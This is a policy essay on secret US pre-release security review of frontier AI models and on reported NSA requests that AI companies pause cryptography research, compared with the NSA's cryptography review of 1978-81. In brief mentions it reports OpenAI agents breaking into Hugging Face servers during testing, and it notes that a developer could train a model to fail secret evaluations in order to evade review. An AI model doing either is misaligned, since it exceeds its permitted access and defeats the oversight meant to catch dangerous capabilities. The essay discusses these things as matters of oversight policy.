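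An export letter would come closer to imposing secrecy if it covered unpublished training methods. The company could not then explain a method to its overseas offices, and it would need a licence to explain it to many of its foreign engineers at home. But it could still tell any American employee, and the export rules generally exclude published research. The rules also depend on nationality and residence, which are poor guides to who can keep a secret. For example, the visa holder who invented a method might need a licence to read a colleague's improvements to it, even though a US citizen who planned to sell the method to a competitor could lawfully learn it.

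## Inspecting unreleased models, and checking the inspectors

To learn what unreleased models can do, US officials first ordered developers to report on them. Officials now rely mostly on companies that agree to let them test the models.

### From reporting to testing

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security for model weights, and the results of their own safety tests. They did not have to hand over a model or wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

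The government still had agreements to test companies' models. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in spring 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. CAISI, part of NIST, oversees an interagency testing group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its specialists come from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and several departments, including Defense and Energy. They mainly check whether models could help with hacking, biological attacks or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

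Security agencies run most of the voluntary scheme that President Trump's order 14409 added in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives NIST only a consulting role and lets the NSA's director decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". The classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, though TRAINS might still examine it.

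NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark a sturdier basis for review than the 2023 order's computing-power threshold. The benchmark is probably a better measure of danger, because computing power only roughly indicates what a model can do. But its threshold is secret, so developers can't check whether their models meet it, as they could with computing power.

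### How an inspection works

The administration finished the detailed rules, called the framework, by its August 1 deadline but has not published them. Most of the steps in an inspection can still be inferred from the order, the testing agreements and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

A company first asks whether its unfinished model is covered, which it may not know in advance because the threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). If the model is covered, the 30-day access period can begin. The order does not specify whether access means a copy of the weights or permission to use the model on the company's own computers, which is safer for the company.

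Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who asks a guarded model to attack a network may learn only that it refuses, but testing a version without guardrails can show what a thief or a skilled user might get from the model. The test version may therefore be more dangerous than the finished product, which is a good reason for the order's provisions on cybersecurity and insider risk.

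Government specialists run the tests, and their agencies can classify the results. It is less clear who decides what the company is told. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, read the order as leaving this to the NSA's director. The order's text has the director decide the threshold but seems to leave the sharing of assessments to several agencies together.

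The company and the government then choose which customers get early access. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 messages, mostly emails, notifying AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared. The names came from customer lists companies had submitted in confidence. The messages ran from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing customers more than two months after GPT-5.6's wide release.

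### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On June 24, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

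OpenAI complied but said it did not think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The limited preview began on June 26, and the administration had approved a wide launch by July 8, so the delay lasted about 12 days.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat. This is plausible but not the whole explanation. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before those controls. Anthropic had also limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April, so companies were already using staged releases without government pressure. Even then, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 more organisations.

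Critics had expected something like this. Shortly before the June order, President Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). An essay in Lawfare raised a narrower concern, that voluntary review could become licensing. By the end of June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it had. The complaint is not simply partisan, since the foundation is on the political right and the Center for American Progress is on the left.

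The law does not require developers to get permission to release a model. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But if a company agrees to a government request, there is no order for a court to block. The company may agree because it wants to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), or because an export letter could cut off its foreign customers.

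"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for the few companies with the most to lose, but less so for others. The framework expressly does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. An ordinary licensing law would also give applicants protections such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal, none of which is known to exist here. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

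### The NSA's growing role

VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but named neither the models nor his sources. These might include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the report reveals few new decisions. The NSA has said that it isn't slowing AI, and outsiders can't tell who is right because there is no public count of reviews.

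There is better evidence that influence has moved from CAISI towards the security agencies. The order gives the NSA the key decision. Budd also cited a Wall Street Journal report from June 9 that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which described security weaknesses that American businesses needed to know about. Budd asked the White House to let that work continue.

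CAISI is still part of the process. VandeHei reported that companies took their recent cryptography findings to both CAISI and the NSA. The NSA has far more people who understand advanced hacking, which is a good reason to involve it. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it could benefit from keeping a model's abilities to itself. It also has much less experience publishing its work than a standards institute does.

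### The argument over confidentiality

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could escape review by training a model to fail them. A hostile government could learn from them which attacks American officials fear most. Companies also share more when they trust officials not to reveal their plans and customers to competitors.

Most critics accept at least part of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised a letter whose signers, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, conceded that officials might need to withhold portions of the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework, but its *Complaint* (2026) does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The main dispute is over who takes part, how officials choose trusted partners, and what law they rely on.

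Keeping the procedure secret favours the companies that already know it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Smaller developers can't plan for rules they haven't seen. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Conner describes a hypothetical abuse in which officials clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything similar has happened, but the public would have no obvious way to find out.

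Secrecy also hinders safety research. During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, released their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that these researchers can't know whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

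### What the freedom-of-information request obtained

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that the government had produced 132 pages of records, though Marcus judged the framework only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

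In their letter of October 30, they listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record was the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited only a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the scheme, and it withheld that draft partly on the grounds that it was legal advice.

The government's strongest claim is for withholding the 28 messages about trusted partners, because the freedom-of-information law protects confidential commercial information. Its claim over the framework looks weaker. The letter relies partly on the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But on August 3, a White House official defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may have classified it later. Executive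 Order 13526 allows this even after someone has requested a document, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. The letter also warns of "grave damage" to national security, which is not the wording the order uses for any of its three classification levels.

The government also claims the exemption for internal deliberations. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use that exemption to withhold the working law they apply. A finished framework that officials have shown to companies looks more like working law than internal debate. But the government has also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect a document even after the president has made a decision.

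Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. A ruling in 2027 might still establish an important principle, but several new models could go through review before then.

### Congress and the inspectors general

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, although their staff need one. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, which should give those committees a strong claim to learn about the NSA's model reviews. But other committees supervise the Commerce Department and the Treasury, so no committee sees the whole process by default. A member who learns of a bad decision in a secret briefing can question officials or try to cut an agency's budget, but usually can't explain the problem to voters.

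Congress has more leverage when the administration needs something from it. In July 2026 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. It depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share security information, and that protection was due to expire on September 30. A senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Committees could have demanded to see the programme's terms before extending the protection.

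Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, and those at the NSA and the Commerce Department can read classified files. But the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 belong to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. The Defense Secretary can also stop some audits of intelligence matters, though the inspector general must then notify Congress. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and their successors may hesitate to challenge a White House priority.

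Classification appeals offer little help. Cleared employees can challenge a classification, and any member of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document. The agency can take a year before the requester may go to the appeals panel, which already has a long backlog. Agencies need not review information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit, so others can't easily use this route to seek the framework while Protect Democracy's case continues. If the government asks a company to wait by telephone, there may be no classified document to appeal about.

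### Whistleblowers with and without clearances

An employee with a clearance can lawfully report a problem, but only to authorized recipients. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets agency employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

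The Act was not written for voluntary model reviews. An engineer who tests a model under an NSA contract would probably qualify as a contractor, but one who learns of a classified finding only because the company signed a nondisclosure agreement might not. An engineer who learns of such a finding would be wise to consult a cleared lawyer or an inspector general before telling a colleague.

Most AI company staff have no clearance, as a critic stresses in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an online post about the June order, so they may not know if the government has warned their employer about a model they are building. Other laws still protect them if they report what they know from their own work. California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general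 or a federal authority. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee reveal a company's trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

These protections have a gap. If the NSA privately warns a company that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the release may break no law, because the scheme is voluntary. The trade-secret protection would not apply, and the California law would protect an uncleared employee only if the employee had reasonable grounds to believe the model was dangerous without having seen the warning.

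### Where secrecy meets disclosure laws

Some governments require AI companies to disclose the kind of information that federal officials might want to keep secret. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted in June that California and New York were regulating frontier models while Congress considered a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The state laws allow considerable secrecy, but European law allows less.

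| Law | What large developers must disclose | What they may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, a public report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days | Passages in public documents that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar information, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Similar passages |
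| EU AI Act | Technical documents, and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No general exemption for American secrets, but EU officials must protect what they receive |

In California, a developer that removes a passage must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The developer makes the first judgement about national security, so even an informal request from the NSA could support a redaction. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an agency could use a contract to keep a finding from the state as well as the public. This exemption is sensible for a genuine defence project, but it could hide a defect in a model that millions of people use.

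The EU exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a commercial model does not qualify just because the NSA has tested it. If American officials classified a finding about the model, EU law could require its developer to explain a risk that US law forbade it to mention. The EU's voluntary code of practice reduces this conflict by letting companies redact their reports to the AI Office when national security laws require it. An informal request from American officials would not meet that condition, so a company might prefer a formal order that it could show to the Europeans.

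A company that has run its own tests can send those results to EU regulators without revealing what American officials found. This doesn't help if the US government discovers a flaw that the company missed and can't reproduce.

### Possible remedies

The simplest improvement would be to publish the framework with sensitive passages removed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a general screen based on computing power or capability. A developer could then tell whether to expect a review. The screen would include some harmless models and might miss a small but dangerous one, but officials could update it as models improved.

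Agencies could also publish counts, as the Patent Office does for secrecy orders. For example, a quarterly notice might report that agencies had reviewed nine models, asked for changes to three and delayed two by a median of 14 days. So few companies build frontier models that readers might guess which ones were involved, but publishing six months late would make this harder. The counts would help settle whether the NSA is slowing AI, though they couldn't show whether a particular delay was wise.

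An expiry date would matter more to a company waiting to release a model. A request to delay release could lapse after 30 days unless a named official sent Congress written reasons for extending it. The official should have to present new evidence for each extension. Otherwise, renewals could become routine, as they have for patent secrecy orders.

Independent review would be the strongest check and the hardest to arrange. Conner wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override restrictions on models. But courts are slow, and judges may defer to officials on technical evidence. A small panel of experts with security clearances, from outside the testing agencies, could examine a delay within days. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research suggests that outsiders can do useful work at that speed. The panel's members would need access to the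 full record. They would also need protection from dismissal, because a president could otherwise stop the reviews by removing them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum.

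## Asking researchers to hold back a result: cryptography in 1978 and 2026

A government that has no power to classify a discovery can still ask the discoverer to keep it secret. The NSA began asking this of academic cryptographers around 1980, after they started publishing on a subject that had largely been limited to intelligence agencies. In late 2026, according to several news organisations, the NSA went further and asked AI companies to pause the research itself.

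### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, about cryptography papers that researchers planned to present at a Cornell University conference that October. He warned that sending such work abroad without a licence could break arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a private member and did not mention his employer. The NSA said it had not asked him to write.

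The letter worked for a while. At MIT, Ronald Rivest and his colleagues stopped mailing their paper on RSA, a new cipher that later protected much of the internet, until lawyers had looked into the question. Martin Hellman of Stanford had arranged for two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, to speak at Cornell. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman gave the talks himself, and prosecutors charged no one.

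The following spring, the Patent Office placed secrecy orders on two inventions at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners had developed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios.

Davida had the support of his university's chancellor, Werner Baum, who protested publicly and took the matter up with federal officials. The government withdrew the order in June 1978, after about two months. Nicolai, who had no university to support him, went to the press and to Congress, and the government did not withdraw his order until October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, attributed the Davida order to a mistake by mid-level officials.

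Both orders concerned new ways to make codes. The NSA would find it harder to read foreign governments' messages if those governments adopted American inventors' ciphers, but publishing the ciphers put no American's messages at risk. The case for delay was weaker in 1978 than it is in 2026, because publishing an attack on a cipher in use can expose everyone who relies on it.

### The review scheme of 1981

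The NSA's legal position was weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the existing arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing on cryptography. Inman then argued his case in public, which NSA directors had rarely done. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that publication on cryptography could harm national security and suggested a law letting the government restrict a narrow core of the subject, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons.

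Congress passed no such law. Instead the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group that included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their cryptography manuscripts before publication. The agency would reply promptly, identify any passages that worried it and explain why, as far as it could. If an author disagreed, a committee with most of its members chosen by someone other than the NSA could give advice. The author and the journal could still publish.

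Davida dissented, arguing that restraints would hold back the civilian data security that businesses increasingly needed. Some researchers at MIT took part, but sent their papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, so the agency could comment but did not see the papers first.

Researchers submitted dozens of papers to the NSA in the first few years, and the agency asked for changes in only a few, according to accounts from the time, though the exact totals are uncertain. The agency may have objected rarely because it was restrained, or because researchers with sensitive results did not submit them.

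The best-documented request to withhold a whole paper failed. By 1989 Merkle was a researcher at Xerox and had designed fast ciphers that ran in software. Xerox showed his paper on them to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but Merkle had already sent copies to reviewers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

The scheme faded because it was voluntary and the field became larger and more international. By the mid-1980s cryptographers had their own conferences in the United States and Europe, and an author in Israel or Belgium had little reason to consult an American agency. In 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an identification method by Adi Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had already described it in public talks. The government soon withdrew the order. Shamir credited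 the NSA with helping, and the agency had apparently accepted that some work could no longer be made secret.

An earlier request to a company led to much longer secrecy. In 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), IBM researchers found a powerful general way to attack such ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret until Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered and published it around 1990. IBM had designed DES to resist the attack, so the secrecy did not expose DES users. But it did not help the designers of other ciphers, such as Japan's FEAL, which turned out to be vulnerable.

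### What the AI models found

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that outsiders cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the most common systems of this kind. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST has standardised post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Governments and companies were already replacing the old systems before 2026, but slowly.

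AI companies announced three sets of findings that year, and much of the public alarm came from confusing them.

| Finding | What the company published | What it affects | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES | Full papers, July 28 | A proposed signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds | Any system in use |
| Anthropic's work on lattices, a type of mathematics behind some post-quantum standards | Papers, November 30 | The theoretical safety margin of some post-quantum encryption | Present-day systems in practice, since the attack needs an enormous quantum computer |
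| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately | Only the fact that they exist, December 5 | Some cryptography now in use, which nobody has named | NIST's post-quantum standards, according to the companies |

The last of these findings prompted the government's warning. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. Users would have to switch to another method.

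The companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards covers only the secret weaknesses. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reported that the lattice papers do concern two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, one of NIST's standards. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. That seems reasonable, since nobody has built a quantum computer able to break even the older systems.

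It is harder to judge how serious the secret weaknesses are. Johnson noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses broke any standard completely or only undermined the assumptions behind it. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Both accounts are compatible with "no immediate threat", but the absence of an immediate threat is little evidence about the threat in two years.

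In a July post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained why outsiders cannot easily check some attacks. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverer can share the code so that anyone can confirm that it recovers keys. An attack that only reduces an impossibly large amount of work takes experts much longer to verify. Anthropic needed two researchers working for nearly a month to become confident in its AES result, which the model had found in a week.

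The best outside confirmation of the secret findings comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The NSA had briefed his agency, so his view may not be fully independent of the American one.

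### From open publication to a reported pause

Anthropic followed the ordinary practice for a flaw in a proposed standard. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its papers to US officials and industry partners, and published them on July 28 with code demonstrating the HAWK attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems, and said the answer would need input from universities, government and industry.

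Private discussions about that problem had been going on since the summer, months before the public learned of them. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption.

Meanwhile, the government was speeding up its own switch to post-quantum cryptography. President Trump ordered the faster switch on June 22, 2026, and two days later Vought (2026), in the White House budget office memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told federal agencies how to carry it out. On October 1 the NSA announced further measures for national security systems, the military and intelligence networks for which it sets the rules. The NSA described the measures as protection against quantum computers, and its summary did not mention AI.

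Anthropic then paused cryptography work in October and Google did so in November, according to a December 6 Reuters story that Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had also recently paused work that might lead to cryptographic breakthroughs. Anthropic published its lattice papers the same day. If Reuters is right about October, Anthropic apparently still released some of its cryptography research after its pause began.

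On December 2 the government issued two notices that seemed to disagree. In one, the NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA, joined by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

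The two notices can both be right if they concern different periods. The NSA was advising the owners of national security systems, who may need to keep a message secret for decades. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a better attack exists. That matters less for a shopper's card number, which will usually have expired by then.

*Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (Associated Press, PBS News, 2026) reported the warning. Eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the call to upgrade, but neither notice named the affected algorithms. By the end of the week, rumours had spread that RSA was broken, and cryptocurrency prices had plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quoted a US official as saying that "people don't need to hoard food".

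In their joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their findings, and said they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They also promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Reuters reported the next day that the NSA was considering much wider restrictions. According to two unnamed people, the agency had shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The rules would also give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results and have companies limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

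### Conflicting accounts of the pause

The accounts agree that officials and companies discussed holding back research, but differ on who asked, who complied and whether the NSA made any such request.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 3 | The New York Times | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
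| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies restricted access to their findings and consulted the government on disclosure; they announced no pause | Public statement |
| December 6 | VandeHei | The Trump administration asked the companies to pause; it is unclear whether all did | Unnamed sources |
| December 6 | Reuters | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request | Two unnamed people |
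| December 8 | NSA | The agency is not slowing AI | Public denial |

The account of the New York Times story comes from *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA began. Constantin notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) that Reuters was the first to report a pause at Google.

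There probably was a request of some kind. Three news organisations reported one within four days, although they may have relied on some of the same sources. When Reuters called, OpenAI did not deny the story and instead pointed to the joint statement. In a podcast released the same day, Sam Altman said that deciding "who sees what when" in code-breaking research was properly the government's job. He did not confirm a pause, but he would have had little reason to defend the government's role so firmly if nothing had happened.

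The NSA's denial still deserves some weight because it is on the record, unlike the reports of a request. "Not slowing AI" might mean only that the agency had left general AI development alone. But Barrett describes the NSA as pushing back on the reports that it had asked for a pause in encryption research, which contradicts them more directly. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration as a whole, so the White House or the Commerce Department may have made it instead. The companies could settle the question by publishing any written record of what they received.

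### What authority the government has named

Nobody has publicly named a law that would require the companies to stop. Reuters could not determine whether the draft rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) also describes the NSA's legal authority as unclear, but goes further than Reuters in saying the agency has already "directed" the companies to limit their research.

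Official statements suggest that the government is relying on companies' promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on December 5 that AI companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". He called cooperation essential and cited no statute. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, covers replacing cryptography in the government's own systems.

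The powers described earlier would be awkward to use. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and classification requires the government to have a tie to the information. Officials could create that tie by hiring the companies to do the research under contract, which would also give them an ordinary reason to insist on clearances. An export control letter would be quicker but would not stop American employees from looking for new attacks.

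The proposed limit on customers depends least on the law, because companies may set their own terms of use. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The limit is hard to apply because an attacker and a professor testing a cipher may type the same request. Democracy Now! reports that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research, leaving that research to the NSA and researchers it approves.

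### The case for holding back

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could take the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A thief can steal an attack only after someone has worked it out, and a finished attack, like a training method, is much easier to steal than model weights. On this view, a company that keeps finding attacks is accumulating dangerous material faster than anyone can repair the systems involved.

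A pause only partly protects against theft. If Chinese spies stole the model itself, they could run the research that Anthropic had declined to do. Rivals also learned from the government's own warning that there was something to find in cryptography now in use, which helps them decide whether to spend a large amount of computing power looking for it.

Officials also need time for the upgrade. Replacing cryptography means changing browsers, servers, bank terminals and equipment that may have been installed years ago by a company that no longer exists. Even organisations that hurry will need months, and the joint statement gives a 2027 date for two of the world's best-resourced companies. Publishing a practical attack before then would harm innocent people who still rely on the old cryptography.

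Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts this part of the argument. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies and security agencies, and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she objects to slowing the research. A company can keep an attack confidential for six months while it continues to look for others, and defenders then learn how far the problem extends.

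An official could reply that this distinction assumes the companies can keep secrets. If they can't, every month of research gives spies more to steal. The objection has some merit, but it supports moving the work to a small, well-protected group more than it supports stopping. The New York Times account suggests that the NSA had such a group in mind, while Reuters' sources describe something closer to halting the research.

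Altman's support is also worth taking seriously, because his company would give up some of its own research. He told the podcast that encryption was a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. But after the staged release of GPT-5.6, he has reasons to avoid a quarrel with officials.

### The case against

Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which is the best evidence that others could find them too. The companies said in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

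Cost is unlikely to deter a government from trying to rediscover a withheld result. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on model use for the HAWK attack, and its researcher was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. A rival would need an equally capable model, which is a real obstacle for now. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability and may not apply to cryptography. Even if a rival does rediscover the result, a short delay gives defenders time to finish some of the repairs.

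Defenders' more immediate complaint is that they cannot tell from the December warnings whether to replace RSA, elliptic curves or something else first. A bank, for example, cannot replace everything at once. The Rupture Brief notes that Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics and that the companies did not say whether it was affected. The owners of a system that is hard to upgrade might take a costly precaution they do not need, or dismiss a warning they should heed.

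The government can answer that naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and that defenders already know to move to the new standards. According to Reuters, the vague warning did prompt Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to speed up their upgrades. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the operators of critical systems, in confidence, which algorithms to replace first, without explaining the attack.

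A pause could also leave the new standards less tested just as users adopt them. Green argued in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. Failed public attacks would give users more confidence in the new standards, and a successful one would expose a flaw before billions of devices depend on them. I find this the most persuasive objection to a broad pause, because it applies even if every official acts in good faith. A narrower request could cover only attacks on old systems, leaving the companies free to test the new ones.

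Many cryptographers doubt that good faith. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, explains why. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted calls while government agencies held the keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Castro argues from this episode that the government's own safeguards can create weaknesses, which outsiders find only if they are free to look.

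His other example, which is more damaging to the NSA, is Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating the random numbers used to make keys. The NSA influenced the standard, which contained fixed values. Whoever chose those values could have kept a matching secret that made the output predictable. Researchers pointed out the danger in 2007, but NIST withdrew the method only after documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed the NSA's efforts to weaken cryptography.

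This history makes it hard to accept letting the NSA see new attacks first, because the agency could exploit them until others finished fixing their systems. Since 2017 the government has had a public charter for deciding when to disclose software and hardware flaws it knows about, but nobody has said whether officials would apply it to a mathematical discovery that a company showed them.

The agency's record is mixed, however. It consulted with IBM on a cipher that resisted an attack unknown to the public, although critics also blamed the agency for the cipher's short key. In December 2026 it urged people to abandon the weakened cryptography, which is hard to explain if its main aim was to exploit it. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The agency still has a conflict of interest, but the warning suggests that it took its defensive role seriously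 in this case.

Castro wants the United States to preserve both open research and responsible disclosure, but his argument does not fully address an attack that works today against a system nobody can replace before next year. Goldwasser's position handles that case better because she accepts caution about disclosure. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products and could gain or lose from new rules, but that doesn't affect whether her distinction between disclosure and research is sound.

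Reuters' sources also objected that non-American cryptographers might be barred from their own results. A clearance rule could therefore shut out experts the agency needs, the same problem the June export order created at Anthropic.

### Judging a request to hold back

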